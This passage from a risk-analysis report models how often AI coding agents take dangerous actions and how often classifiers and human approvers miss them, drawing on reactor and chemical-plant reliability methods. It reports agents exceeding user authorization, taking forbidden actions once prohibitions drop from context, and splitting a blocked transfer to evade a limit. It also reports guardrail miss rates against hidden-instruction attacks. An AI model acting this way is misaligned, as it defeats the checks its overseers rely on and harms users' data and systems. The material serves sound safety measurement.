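The analyst also has to decide when an opportunity begins. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions a year, the agent could open a file containing the password for the company's main database. It finds the password in 200 of those sessions and misuses it in 20. The propensity is 2% if the opportunity begins when the password is within reach, and 10% if it begins when the agent finds it. Under the first definition, a model that searches more thoroughly has a higher propensity even if it is no more likely to misuse a password it finds.

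Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured this distinction in an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model had to harm someone or lose an assigned goal. They split the rate of harmful actions into how often the model resolved this conflict and how often it then chose harm. In their simulated workplaces, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, and less from refusals. The more facts the model had to discover for itself, the less often it acted harmfully. An analyst who takes such a low rate as evidence of restraint could badly underestimate how often a model that is better at discovering facts would act harmfully.

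Analysts also have to define where an attempt ends. Bouke counts any action directed at something off-limits as an attempt, whatever the agent's intention and even if a barrier blocks it. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. The propensity is 92% if all attempts count, but 12% if only successful ones do. The 12% already reflects the barriers, so using it as the propensity in the tree would count them twice. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

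### Order of barriers and types of harm

If the reviewers in the worked example acted before the guardrail, with the same miss rates, they would catch 3 attempts a year instead of 0.3, and the guardrail would block 15.3 instead of 18. Severe losses would stay at 0.17 a year, but the reviewers would seem to contribute ten times as much.

In practice, the miss rates probably change with the order, because each barrier receives only what the earlier ones let through. In Cursor, a coding tool, lists of allowed commands and isolated workspaces cover many of the agent's actions. According to Cursor's *Auto Review*, only a small share of actions need review by its AI classifier. The classifier's miss rate should therefore come from tests on the actions that reach it. The formula above puts the environment after human review, so an analyst would have to reorder its terms for a tool like Cursor.

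Each type of harm needs its own tree, because backups can undo a deletion but nobody can recall leaked records. If recovery from a leak always fails and the other inputs stay the same, the worked example gives 1.7 severe leaks a year instead of 0.17 severe deletions. *Safety Graph* (2026) likewise uses a separate tree for each initiating event in industrial control systems.

Analysts can then add up the expected losses if they count each incident once. In *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, Politano (2026) recommends that banks recording agent risks file each incident under one main event, even if it had several causes. A deletion prompted by a hacker's hidden instructions would appear once, as an unauthorized action, with the hidden instructions listed as a cause. Srivastava also separates deliberate misuse by people from system failures and adds a category for harm from a system that works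 exactly as intended.

Some analysts begin with a limit on the total probability of harm and divide it among the trees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000. It splits this equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its operators, so each has a limit of 1 in 40,000. An equal split is simple, but it doesn't account for which harm is more likely.

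### How the situation changes propensity

Measuring a model's propensity once and multiplying it by the number of opportunities in any deployment can give a wrong estimate, and an experiment at Tencent's Zhuque Lab shows why. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. Each job came with prohibitions, such as not deleting any messages, and the agent could always finish or stop without breaking them.

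The experiment varied three conditions independently:

- **Pressure:** the job was either routine or urgent.
- **Lost instructions:** partway through, the software either kept the full history or replaced it with a summary that left out the prohibitions. Real agents also rely on summaries when their history grows too long.
- **Opportunity:** late in the job, a tool that could carry out the forbidden action either became available or did not.

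This gave eight combinations. Each model did six jobs five times under each combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. Ying and colleagues counted a loss of control only when an unauthorized action had an effect outside the agent. Combining the two levels of pressure leaves four groups of 300 runs:

| Prohibitions still in the agent's history? | Forbidden action available? | Loss of control | 95% range |
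|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.33% | 6.5–13.2% |
| No | No | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| No | Yes | 55% | 49.3–60.5% |

Ying and colleagues emphasize that lost instructions and opportunity have a much larger effect together than separately. Part of this result follows from the design, because an agent cannot carry out a forbidden action that is unavailable. An event tree also gives a rate of zero for the two conditions without opportunity, since it multiplies by an opportunity frequency of zero. The other two conditions are more informative. With the same models, jobs and tools, agents took forbidden actions in 9.33% of runs when the prohibitions were present and 55% when they were missing, about six times as often.

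Urgency mattered less. When the forbidden action was available and the prohibitions were missing, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

A follow-up with ten new urgent jobs supports the same explanation. Without the prohibitions, 62% of 250 runs ended in a loss of control, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 92%. When the researchers restored the prohibitions and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero. On four of those jobs, summaries that kept the prohibitions also produced no losses of control in 100 runs. The researchers built these situations, and they caution that their pooled figures "are not deployment rates".

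The two-factor formula still holds, because propensity is conditional on the opportunity. Treating propensity as a constant property of the model is a mistake, and it matters most when the same condition affects both factors. In a long session, for example, an agent may be more likely both to lose its instructions and to reach powerful tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a company's sessions lose their instructions, and that these sessions contain half of the opportunities. If the measured rates of 55% without instructions and 9.33% with them apply, the expected number of attempts in 1,000 opportunities is 322. Using the average propensity across all sessions, 13.9%, would give only 139.

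The remedy is to divide opportunities into types and add the results:

f(attempt) = f(O₁) × P(A | O₁) + f(O₂) × P(A | O₂) + …

Reactor analysts separate power cuts caused by storms from those caused by equipment. For agents, it is harder to decide which differences deserve a separate type. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested 12 features of the situation on 23 models, with more than 600,000 samples. The largest effects reported in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with people's wishes, telling the model not to act against those wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Even four yes-or-no features would make 16 types of opportunity, each needing its own estimate of propensity.

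In Bouke's analysis, what an agent attempts depends on what is available in its environment and what has already been blocked. Its chance of success depends on which action it chooses. Changing an agent's tools can therefore change several factors in the tree at once.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

The tree is often more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how many losses will occur. Dividing the new model's formula by the old one's gives the relative change, and any factor that stayed the same cancels out. The company therefore doesn't need to know how many opportunities its agents meet, if that number hasn't changed. If training cuts propensity from 2% to 0.5% and nothing else changes, severe losses fall by three quarters, from 0.17 to 0.0425 a year in the worked example.

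Measuring the change in propensity requires putting both models in the same situations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes one method, in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its final response, and have the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviors whose real frequency changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agents are the hardest to test this way because their behavior depends on files, networks and other systems that a saved conversation does not reproduce.

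Propensity is also hard to measure when opportunities are rare. OpenAI tested five of its models on the same roughly 100,000 conversations, enough to detect a behavior that appears in about 0.003% of them. But if only 1 session in 1,000 contains an opportunity, 100,000 sessions contain about 100. A model with a propensity of 2% would make about two attempts, and one with a propensity of 0.5% would probably make none, so the test could not reliably distinguish them.

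Researchers can instead build tests in which every run contains an opportunity. Srivastava calculates that even then, showing with 95% confidence that propensity is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without an attempt. The choice of situations also affects the result. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no bad behavior in the first versions of their tests and had to change them until some appeared. Training might work better in situations like the ones in those tests than in the ones users create.

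Even an accurate measurement of propensity gives the change in severe losses only if the probabilities on the other branches stay the same. They may change, for example, because training can remove the attempts that were easiest to stop. Suppose that 16 of the original 20 attempts are crude and 4 are subtle, and that the guardrail misses 5% of the crude ones and 30% of the subtle ones. It then misses 2 of the 20, which is the 10% in the worked example. If training eliminates every crude attempt, attempts fall by 80%, but the guardrail still misses 1.2 of the remaining 4, so severe losses fall by only 40%, to 0.102 a year.

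People may also give a better-behaved model more freedom. According to Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model seemed unusually reliable, so the company's staff used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. Anthropic's risk report on the model calls it the best-aligned the company had released, but also more capable of working around restrictions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the company's comparison of the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner would.

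In Ozer and colleagues' model, greater capability influences four of the five stages and has the strongest link to simulated incidents, although that result depends on their assumptions. Human review can weaken even without a new AI model. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

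These changes can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose propensity falls from 2% to 0.5%, but opportunities double, the guardrail's miss rate rises to 20% and the reviewers' miss rate rises to 95%. The worked example then gives 0.19 severe losses a year, slightly more than before training.

Old logs can show some of these changes in advance. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using a current agent's logs to predict the risk after a change: everything the change does not replace must stay the same, and the agent must not behave differently because it knows about the change. If the change is a new model, the logs show what would happen in sessions where it acts exactly as the old one did, but not what would happen after it does something different.

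Zhao and colleagues tested two new guardrails that let an agent try again after a refusal. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either guardrail was acceptable. They then restarted only the blocked runs from saved copies of the agent's workspace. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

A company does not have to repeat every measurement when it changes models. Srivastava proposes recording how strongly each piece of evidence depends on each part of the system. A test showing that a read-only account cannot delete files hardly depends on the model, so it needs only a quick review. The guardrail's miss rate depends heavily on which actions the model attempts, so the company should measure it again.

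## How often do guardrails and human reviewers miss a dangerous action?

Researchers measure a miss rate by giving a guardrail or a reviewer a set of actions already judged dangerous and counting how many get through. The rate depends heavily on which actions are in the set. Published miss rates for the permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, range from 5.7% to 81%.

### How one guardrail works

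By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Its "auto mode" replaces most of those requests with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes for an action:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter.
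2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the action. This group includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same action at length and can overrule the first. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read tool outputs, because attackers can hide instructions in files and web pages.

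Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also releases dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, and these make up more than half of the overeager actions missed. Anthropic could lower the miss rate by removing the second stage, but about one ordinary action in 12 would then be blocked.

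The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. About 9 were misses, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30%. The range for synthetic leaks is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but it covers only one type of harm, and the leaks were generated for the test.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

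In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

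### Coverage and accuracy

A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, tested for misjudged permission. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent received 128 requests in simulated workplaces, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs. The user's goal was clear, but the exact targets often were not, and similar jobs belonging to other people were next to the user's own. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorized. An AI judge applied the rule to each action, and a human checker agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 actions.

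The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe:

| What happened to the unsafe action | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the classifier | 51 | 35.9% |
| The classifier allowed it | 64 | 45.1% |
| The classifier blocked it | 27 | 19.0% |

Altogether 115 of the 142 went through, a miss rate of 81%, with a 95% range of 74% to 87%. This combines two separate weaknesses. Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the check, which here is 91 of 142, or 64.1%. Accuracy concerns only those 91, of which the classifier missed 64, or 70.3%. With coverage c and a miss rate m among the checked actions, the guardrail's overall miss rate is:

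P(miss) = (1 − c) + c × m = 0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.81

With a perfect classifier, the miss rate would still have been 36%. Improving coverage alone would have left it near 70%, if the classifier did as badly on the newly covered actions.

All 51 unchecked actions were edits to project files. The agent often couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data or cancelling a job, so it edited the file that listed them. The simulation treated that edit as a change to the data or job itself. Some companies run their servers from files like these, and for them, leaving such edits unchecked is a real weakness. Elsewhere, such an edit might do nothing or be easy to reverse. The task of deleting stored data accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions. Without it, the overall miss rate is 37 of 58, or 64%.

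Both the 17% and the 81% can be right, because they describe different actions. Ji and colleagues make the same point and warn against treating their result as a rate for ordinary use. They built their requests around the boundary of the user's permission, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work. The classifier also doesn't process what the tools return, so it often lacks the information needed to identify whose job the agent is about to cancel. Anthropic had accepted this limitation in exchange for protection against hidden instructions. It had also listed cancelling the wrong person's job among the actions that auto mode was designed to block, but the classifier missed 17 of 32 on the job-cancelling tasks.

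The classifier also wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, or 32%, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. It had trouble telling safe actions from dangerous ones and was not simply too lenient.

An analyst should therefore weight each miss rate by the share of attempts of that kind expected in the company's own work. For example, if 80% of attempts resembled Anthropic's overeager actions and 20% resembled the stress test, the guardrail would miss 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 81%, or about 30%. Nobody has published the real mix for a typical company, and it probably affects the overall miss rate more than the uncertainty in either individual rate does.

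### What the guardrail can see

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it removes only files that can be regenerated, but in another, where someone has changed the build script, it deletes the source code and its history.

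Wu and colleagues turned this into a test with 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run would also destroy a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Guardrails that read only text tended to block both or neither. Their own guardrail, Caper, runs the command in an isolated workspace, reports the effects to an AI approver, and restores the workspace if the approver objects. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins, so it could prevent harm only by blocking so many harmless commands that it was nearly unusable.

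Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The built-in classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% doesn't describe Anthropic's product as sold. The comparison is still fair because both versions used the same agent and the same approver model. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where less of the harm was hidden, the share fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

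A guardrail's miss rate also depends on the model it uses. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares models that decide whether a request is authorized. Of 436 forbidden requests, the small Qwen3.5-9B approved 258 (59%) and the larger Qwen3.5-27B approved one. A third model, Safeguard, approved 11, but it also refused 168 of 745 permitted requests. A miss rate measured with one model is therefore almost useless for estimating how often the same guardrail design would miss with a different model.

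Even one product's miss rate changes as its developers work on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a two-week test of auto mode's classifier by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo ran the test again on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

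The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. This may slightly overstate the classifier's performance, since Anthropic had studied the shared attacks. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the results for that set imply that it fell to just under 8%. Anthropic warns against using the 7% figure to estimate the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

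The choice among these figures has a large effect on the tree. In the worked example of agents that might delete a company's data, there would be 1.7 severe losses a year with no guardrail, so the yearly losses are 1.7 times the guardrail's miss rate. Replacing only that rate with measured values gives:

| Test of Claude Code's check | Miss rate (measured) | Severe losses per year (other inputs illustrative) |
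|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| Apollo's attacks, after hardening | 7% | 0.12 |
| Real overeager actions | 17% | 0.29 |
| Stress test, checked actions only | 70.3% | 1.20 |
| Stress test, all unsafe actions | 81% | 1.38 |

The estimates run from one severe loss in ten years to one every nine months.

### Comparing attempts with effects

Researchers can also let an agent work freely and count how many forbidden actions it attempts and how many of those take effect. Dividing the second number by the first gives the combined miss rate of all the barriers in between. In the evaluation that Bouke cites, 3 of 23 attempts succeeded, so the barriers missed 13%.

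Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, counted attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000. Llama 3.1, an older open model, never recommended breaking the rule when it could only write text. When it had a transfer tool and the task required some arithmetic first, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%.

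The 82% and 41% figures come from separate sets of runs, so dividing 41 by 82 doesn't show what share of attempts the barrier missed. The software blocked every forbidden transfer in the runs that produced the 82%, and none in the runs that produced the 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to enforcement, but a barrier that was switched off can't explain why fewer transfers went through. The model may have behaved differently in the two settings. In one example, it tried to send $2,000 at once when the software was blocking, and sent two payments of $1,000 when it was not.

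Measuring a barrier this way requires that the two counts come from the same runs, or from runs that differ only in whether the barrier is on. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is closer to the second design. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read and counted the successful attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. If nothing else differed, the reviewer let through about 31% of the attacks that would have worked without it.

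In the same test, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude models running auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the guardrail switched off. The models themselves resisted almost every attack, so the guardrail had almost none to catch or miss, and the result gives very little information about its miss rate.

### How often people miss

The best measurement of human review so far comes from a controlled study that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

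The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Their miss rate was therefore 86.4%, with a 95% range of about 84% to 88%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and missed 11%. (How often both missed the same command is a matter for the next section.)

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, though, because testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands at the start of a session.

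The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer might look harder at a command that threatens a year of work. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, and people may catch even fewer of the subtle ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default.

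Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. This approval rate can't be converted into a miss rate without knowing how many of the prompts were dangerous. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never read them would approve 100%. The users in Anthropic's data refused 3%, which is 30 times the number of dangerous prompts in this example, but they could still have approved every dangerous one.

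Users reject far more of the agent's plans (39%). A plan describes the whole job before it starts, and people seem to read it. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't evidence that they catch more danger at that stage. A study like the one with the testers, with a dangerous step planted in a plan, could test whether they do.

Some actions also never reach a human reviewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If reviewers in the other sessions miss 86.4% of dangerous actions, people miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864, or about 90%, overall. Both inputs are measured, but the estimate assumes that dangerous actions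 are spread evenly across sessions and that real users miss them at the same rate as the testers.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference fits the study of testers, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so an analyst can't use them as harm rates for all sessions.

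None of this gives a miss rate for someone who carefully reads every command. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for such a person, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How nuclear analysts estimate human error

Reactor risk assessments have needed probabilities for human error from the start, and the field that estimates them is called human reliability analysis. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, cite an estimate that human error contributes 50% to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants.

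The first widely used method of human reliability analysis was the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). The analyst divides a task into steps, such as reading a gauge and turning a valve, and looks up a basic probability of error for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for working conditions, known as performance-shaping factors, and for the chance that someone notices and corrects the mistake. Finally, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the branches of a small event tree of human actions.

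A later method, SPAR-H, is quicker. As Boring and Blackman describe it, the analyst starts with a standard error rate, which depends on whether the task is mainly thinking or acting, and multiplies it by values for eight factors:

P(error) = standard rate × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

In an invented example, an operator normally misdiagnoses a fault once in 100 times, time pressure multiplies that rate by 10, and a confusing display multiplies it by another 5. The estimated probability of misdiagnosis is then 0.01 × 10 × 5, or 0.5. Other factors can improve performance and lower the estimate. The NRC's guide to the method adds a step for dependence between successive errors, which matters whenever one person checks another's work.

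The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides an action into five functions where a failure can occur: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The NRC lists 20 factors that can affect these functions, including the reliability of information, interruption, mental fatigue, and time pressure and stress.

Three of these conditions help explain why people do so badly with approval prompts. The first is time. A reactor crew in a blackout may have half an hour to restore cooling, whereas a permission prompt waits for as long as the user likes. But the agent stops working until the user answers, so each prompt interrupts the user and gives them a reason to answer quickly.

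Most developers are under little stress, and an approval prompt adds little more. Their problem is closer to the interruption and mental fatigue on the NRC's list, and the fall from 17% to 5% over a session is what we would expect from those factors.

The prompt fails most at signaling danger clearly. A dangerous command appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as dozens of harmless ones, so nothing helps the user detect it. Even a user who notices the command may not understand it, because the text may not reveal its effect, as with Wu and colleagues' build instruction. Execution is almost too easy, since approving takes a single keystroke.

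The nuclear probabilities themselves shouldn't go into an agent's event tree, because they describe trained crews following written procedures for emergencies they have practiced. Hunter used a cautious probability of 0.1 for operators at Duane Arnold, and the testers' miss rate was more than eight times that.

The factors are more useful for choosing what to fix. In the worked example, two dangerous actions a year get past the guardrail and reach the reviewers, and recovery fails for 10% of those they approve. If the reviewers are as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, the company should expect 0.19 severe losses a year. Keeping them as fresh as the testers were at the start lowers that only to 0.166. A clearer prompt could, for example, show the files a command would delete. If it let reviewers catch an illustrative 60% of dangerous actions, losses would fall to 0.08 a year.

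## Can the failure probabilities of separate barriers be multiplied?

Analysts can multiply the probabilities along a path if each one is conditional on the failures before it. It is tempting to take a shortcut, which is to test each barrier by itself and multiply the results. For two barriers, the correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The probability that two barriers both miss an action is the first barrier's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate when the first has missed. Using the second barrier's overall miss rate instead is correct only if the barriers are independent, meaning that the second misses equally often whether or not the first has missed. In practice, the second often misses more after the first has missed, because whatever made the action hard for the first to catch can also make it hard for the second.

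Two barriers can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions, both miss between 0% and 1% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, but this assumes the barriers fail independently. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence could understate the risk by a factor of up to 100.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason, such as the bad fuel that stopped both generators in the fault tree example. The analyst knew about the fuel and could enter it separately. For shared causes that nobody has listed one by one, reactor analysts can use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from causes that disable both barriers. If each barrier fails with probability q, then:

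P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If, for illustration, q is 1% and β is 10%, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. That is almost 11 times the figure for independent barriers, and shared causes account for more than 90% of the total.

In this model, adding a third identical barrier helps little, because the same shared causes would disable it too. The probability that all the barriers fail drops only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Halving β instead lowers it to about 1 in 1,700.

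Measured values of β can be much lower than 10%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from American reactor records for 2006 to 2020. When pairs of motor-driven pumps had to start, about 1.07% of failure events disabled both pumps. Each of those events counts as a failure for both pumps, while the others count for only one, so β, the shared fraction of each pump's failures, is about 2%. Even so, if each pump failed to start 1% of the time, both would fail together about 1 time in 3,200, three times as often as independence predicts.

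The share also depends on the equipment and the cause. It was 3.47% among pump failures with environmental causes. The analysts' starting estimate for the strainers that filter cooling water was two to three times the general one, presumably because the same debris can reach every strainer. An analyst who uses a β estimated for different equipment can therefore be wrong by a large factor.

These estimates are getting harder to update because the number of common-cause failures recorded at American plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997 to 2001 to about 3 a year in 2017 to 2020.

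### Dependence between people

THERP, the human-error method from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, has its own formulas for dependence. The analyst judges how closely two actions are linked, for example by how soon one follows the other, and picks one of five levels. In the formulas, k is the chance of an error in the second action when the first has no influence on it. The table uses 1% for both actions:

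| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | With k = 1% | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 5.95% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15.1% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even with low dependence, the chance of a second error after a first is at least 5%. Training a checker to make one mistake in a million instead of one in a hundred would lower that chance only from 5.95% to 5%. Lowering it further requires weakening the dependence between the two people.

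Little evidence supports the floor itself. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the levels had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park replaced the levels with a single number, d, the degree of dependence. The chance of a second error after a first is then d + (1 − d)k. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to d values of 5%, 14.3% and 50%. They estimated d for eight pairs of actions from the errors of students operating a simplified reactor simulator, and got values from 20% to 100%. Dependence tended to be weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display.

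These results are preliminary. Each of the eight pairs had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. The sample therefore leaves out pairs whose errors never coincided, which probably makes dependence look too strong.

### Which barriers get credit?

The chemical industry has a simpler method, layer-of-protection analysis, that largely avoids estimating dependence. As in an event tree, the analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the barriers, but counts only barriers that meet strict conditions. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance published in 2009 after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, lists three. The barrier must be able to prevent the accident without help from another barrier. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other barrier. People must be able to check,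 through tests and records, that it still works.

In the simplest version of the method, the analyst gives no separate credit to a barrier that shares a sensor, valve or operator with another. An alarm that warns of an overfilled tank doesn't count as a barrier by itself, because someone must still decide what to do and stop the flow. Even when the barrier includes those steps, the analyst may not claim a failure probability below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm.

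The guidance also explains why a second person often adds less protection than managers expect. A checker may trust an experienced colleague and look less carefully. If the colleague says which valve to look at, the checker may confirm that it is closed without realizing that it is the wrong valve. The colleague may also take less care because someone else will check the work. Analysts should therefore claim no benefit from the check unless they can explain how the checker could notice an error that the first person missed.

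Many approval prompts would fail that test. The guardrail and the reviewer often check the same command, and sometimes its text doesn't show either of them what the command will do. The build instruction in Wu and colleagues' example could get past both for that reason.

*Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, quotes a related rule from an industrial standard. If a device's failure could both create an emergency and disable the protection against it, engineers may not share that device between the control system and the safety system unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. A vague request to an agent can likewise both initiate an incident and disable a barrier against it, as when "clean up" misleads both Claude Code and its classifier about what the user has authorized.

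Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, tried layer-of-protection analysis on a self-driving factory vehicle. In the example, which uses illustrative numbers, a navigation error that could cause a collision occurs once in ten years. The vehicle has four barriers:

| Barrier | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behavior | 0.1 |
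| Operator who can take over remotely | 0.1 |
| Separate laser-based collision system | 0.01 |
| Emergency stop button | 0.1 |

Multiplying all the failure probabilities gives one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate of one in 100,000 years. Chambers warns that the vehicle's AI and the detection software could fail together if their developers trained them on similar data, but still counts the software's full risk reduction. Without that reduction, the vehicle only just meets the target. If the remote takeover and the emergency stop also depended on the same operator, the strict rule would remove another barrier, and the estimated collision rate would be ten times the target. Chambers concludes that independence "cannot be assumed" for AI systems.

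### Did the testers catch what the classifier missed?

For Claude Code, the overlap between two barriers can be worked out from published counts. In Anthropic's study, paid testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published how many each caught and how many only one of them caught. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
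|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 (derived) | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 (derived) | 116 (derived) |
| Total | 143 | 910 (derived) | 1,053 |

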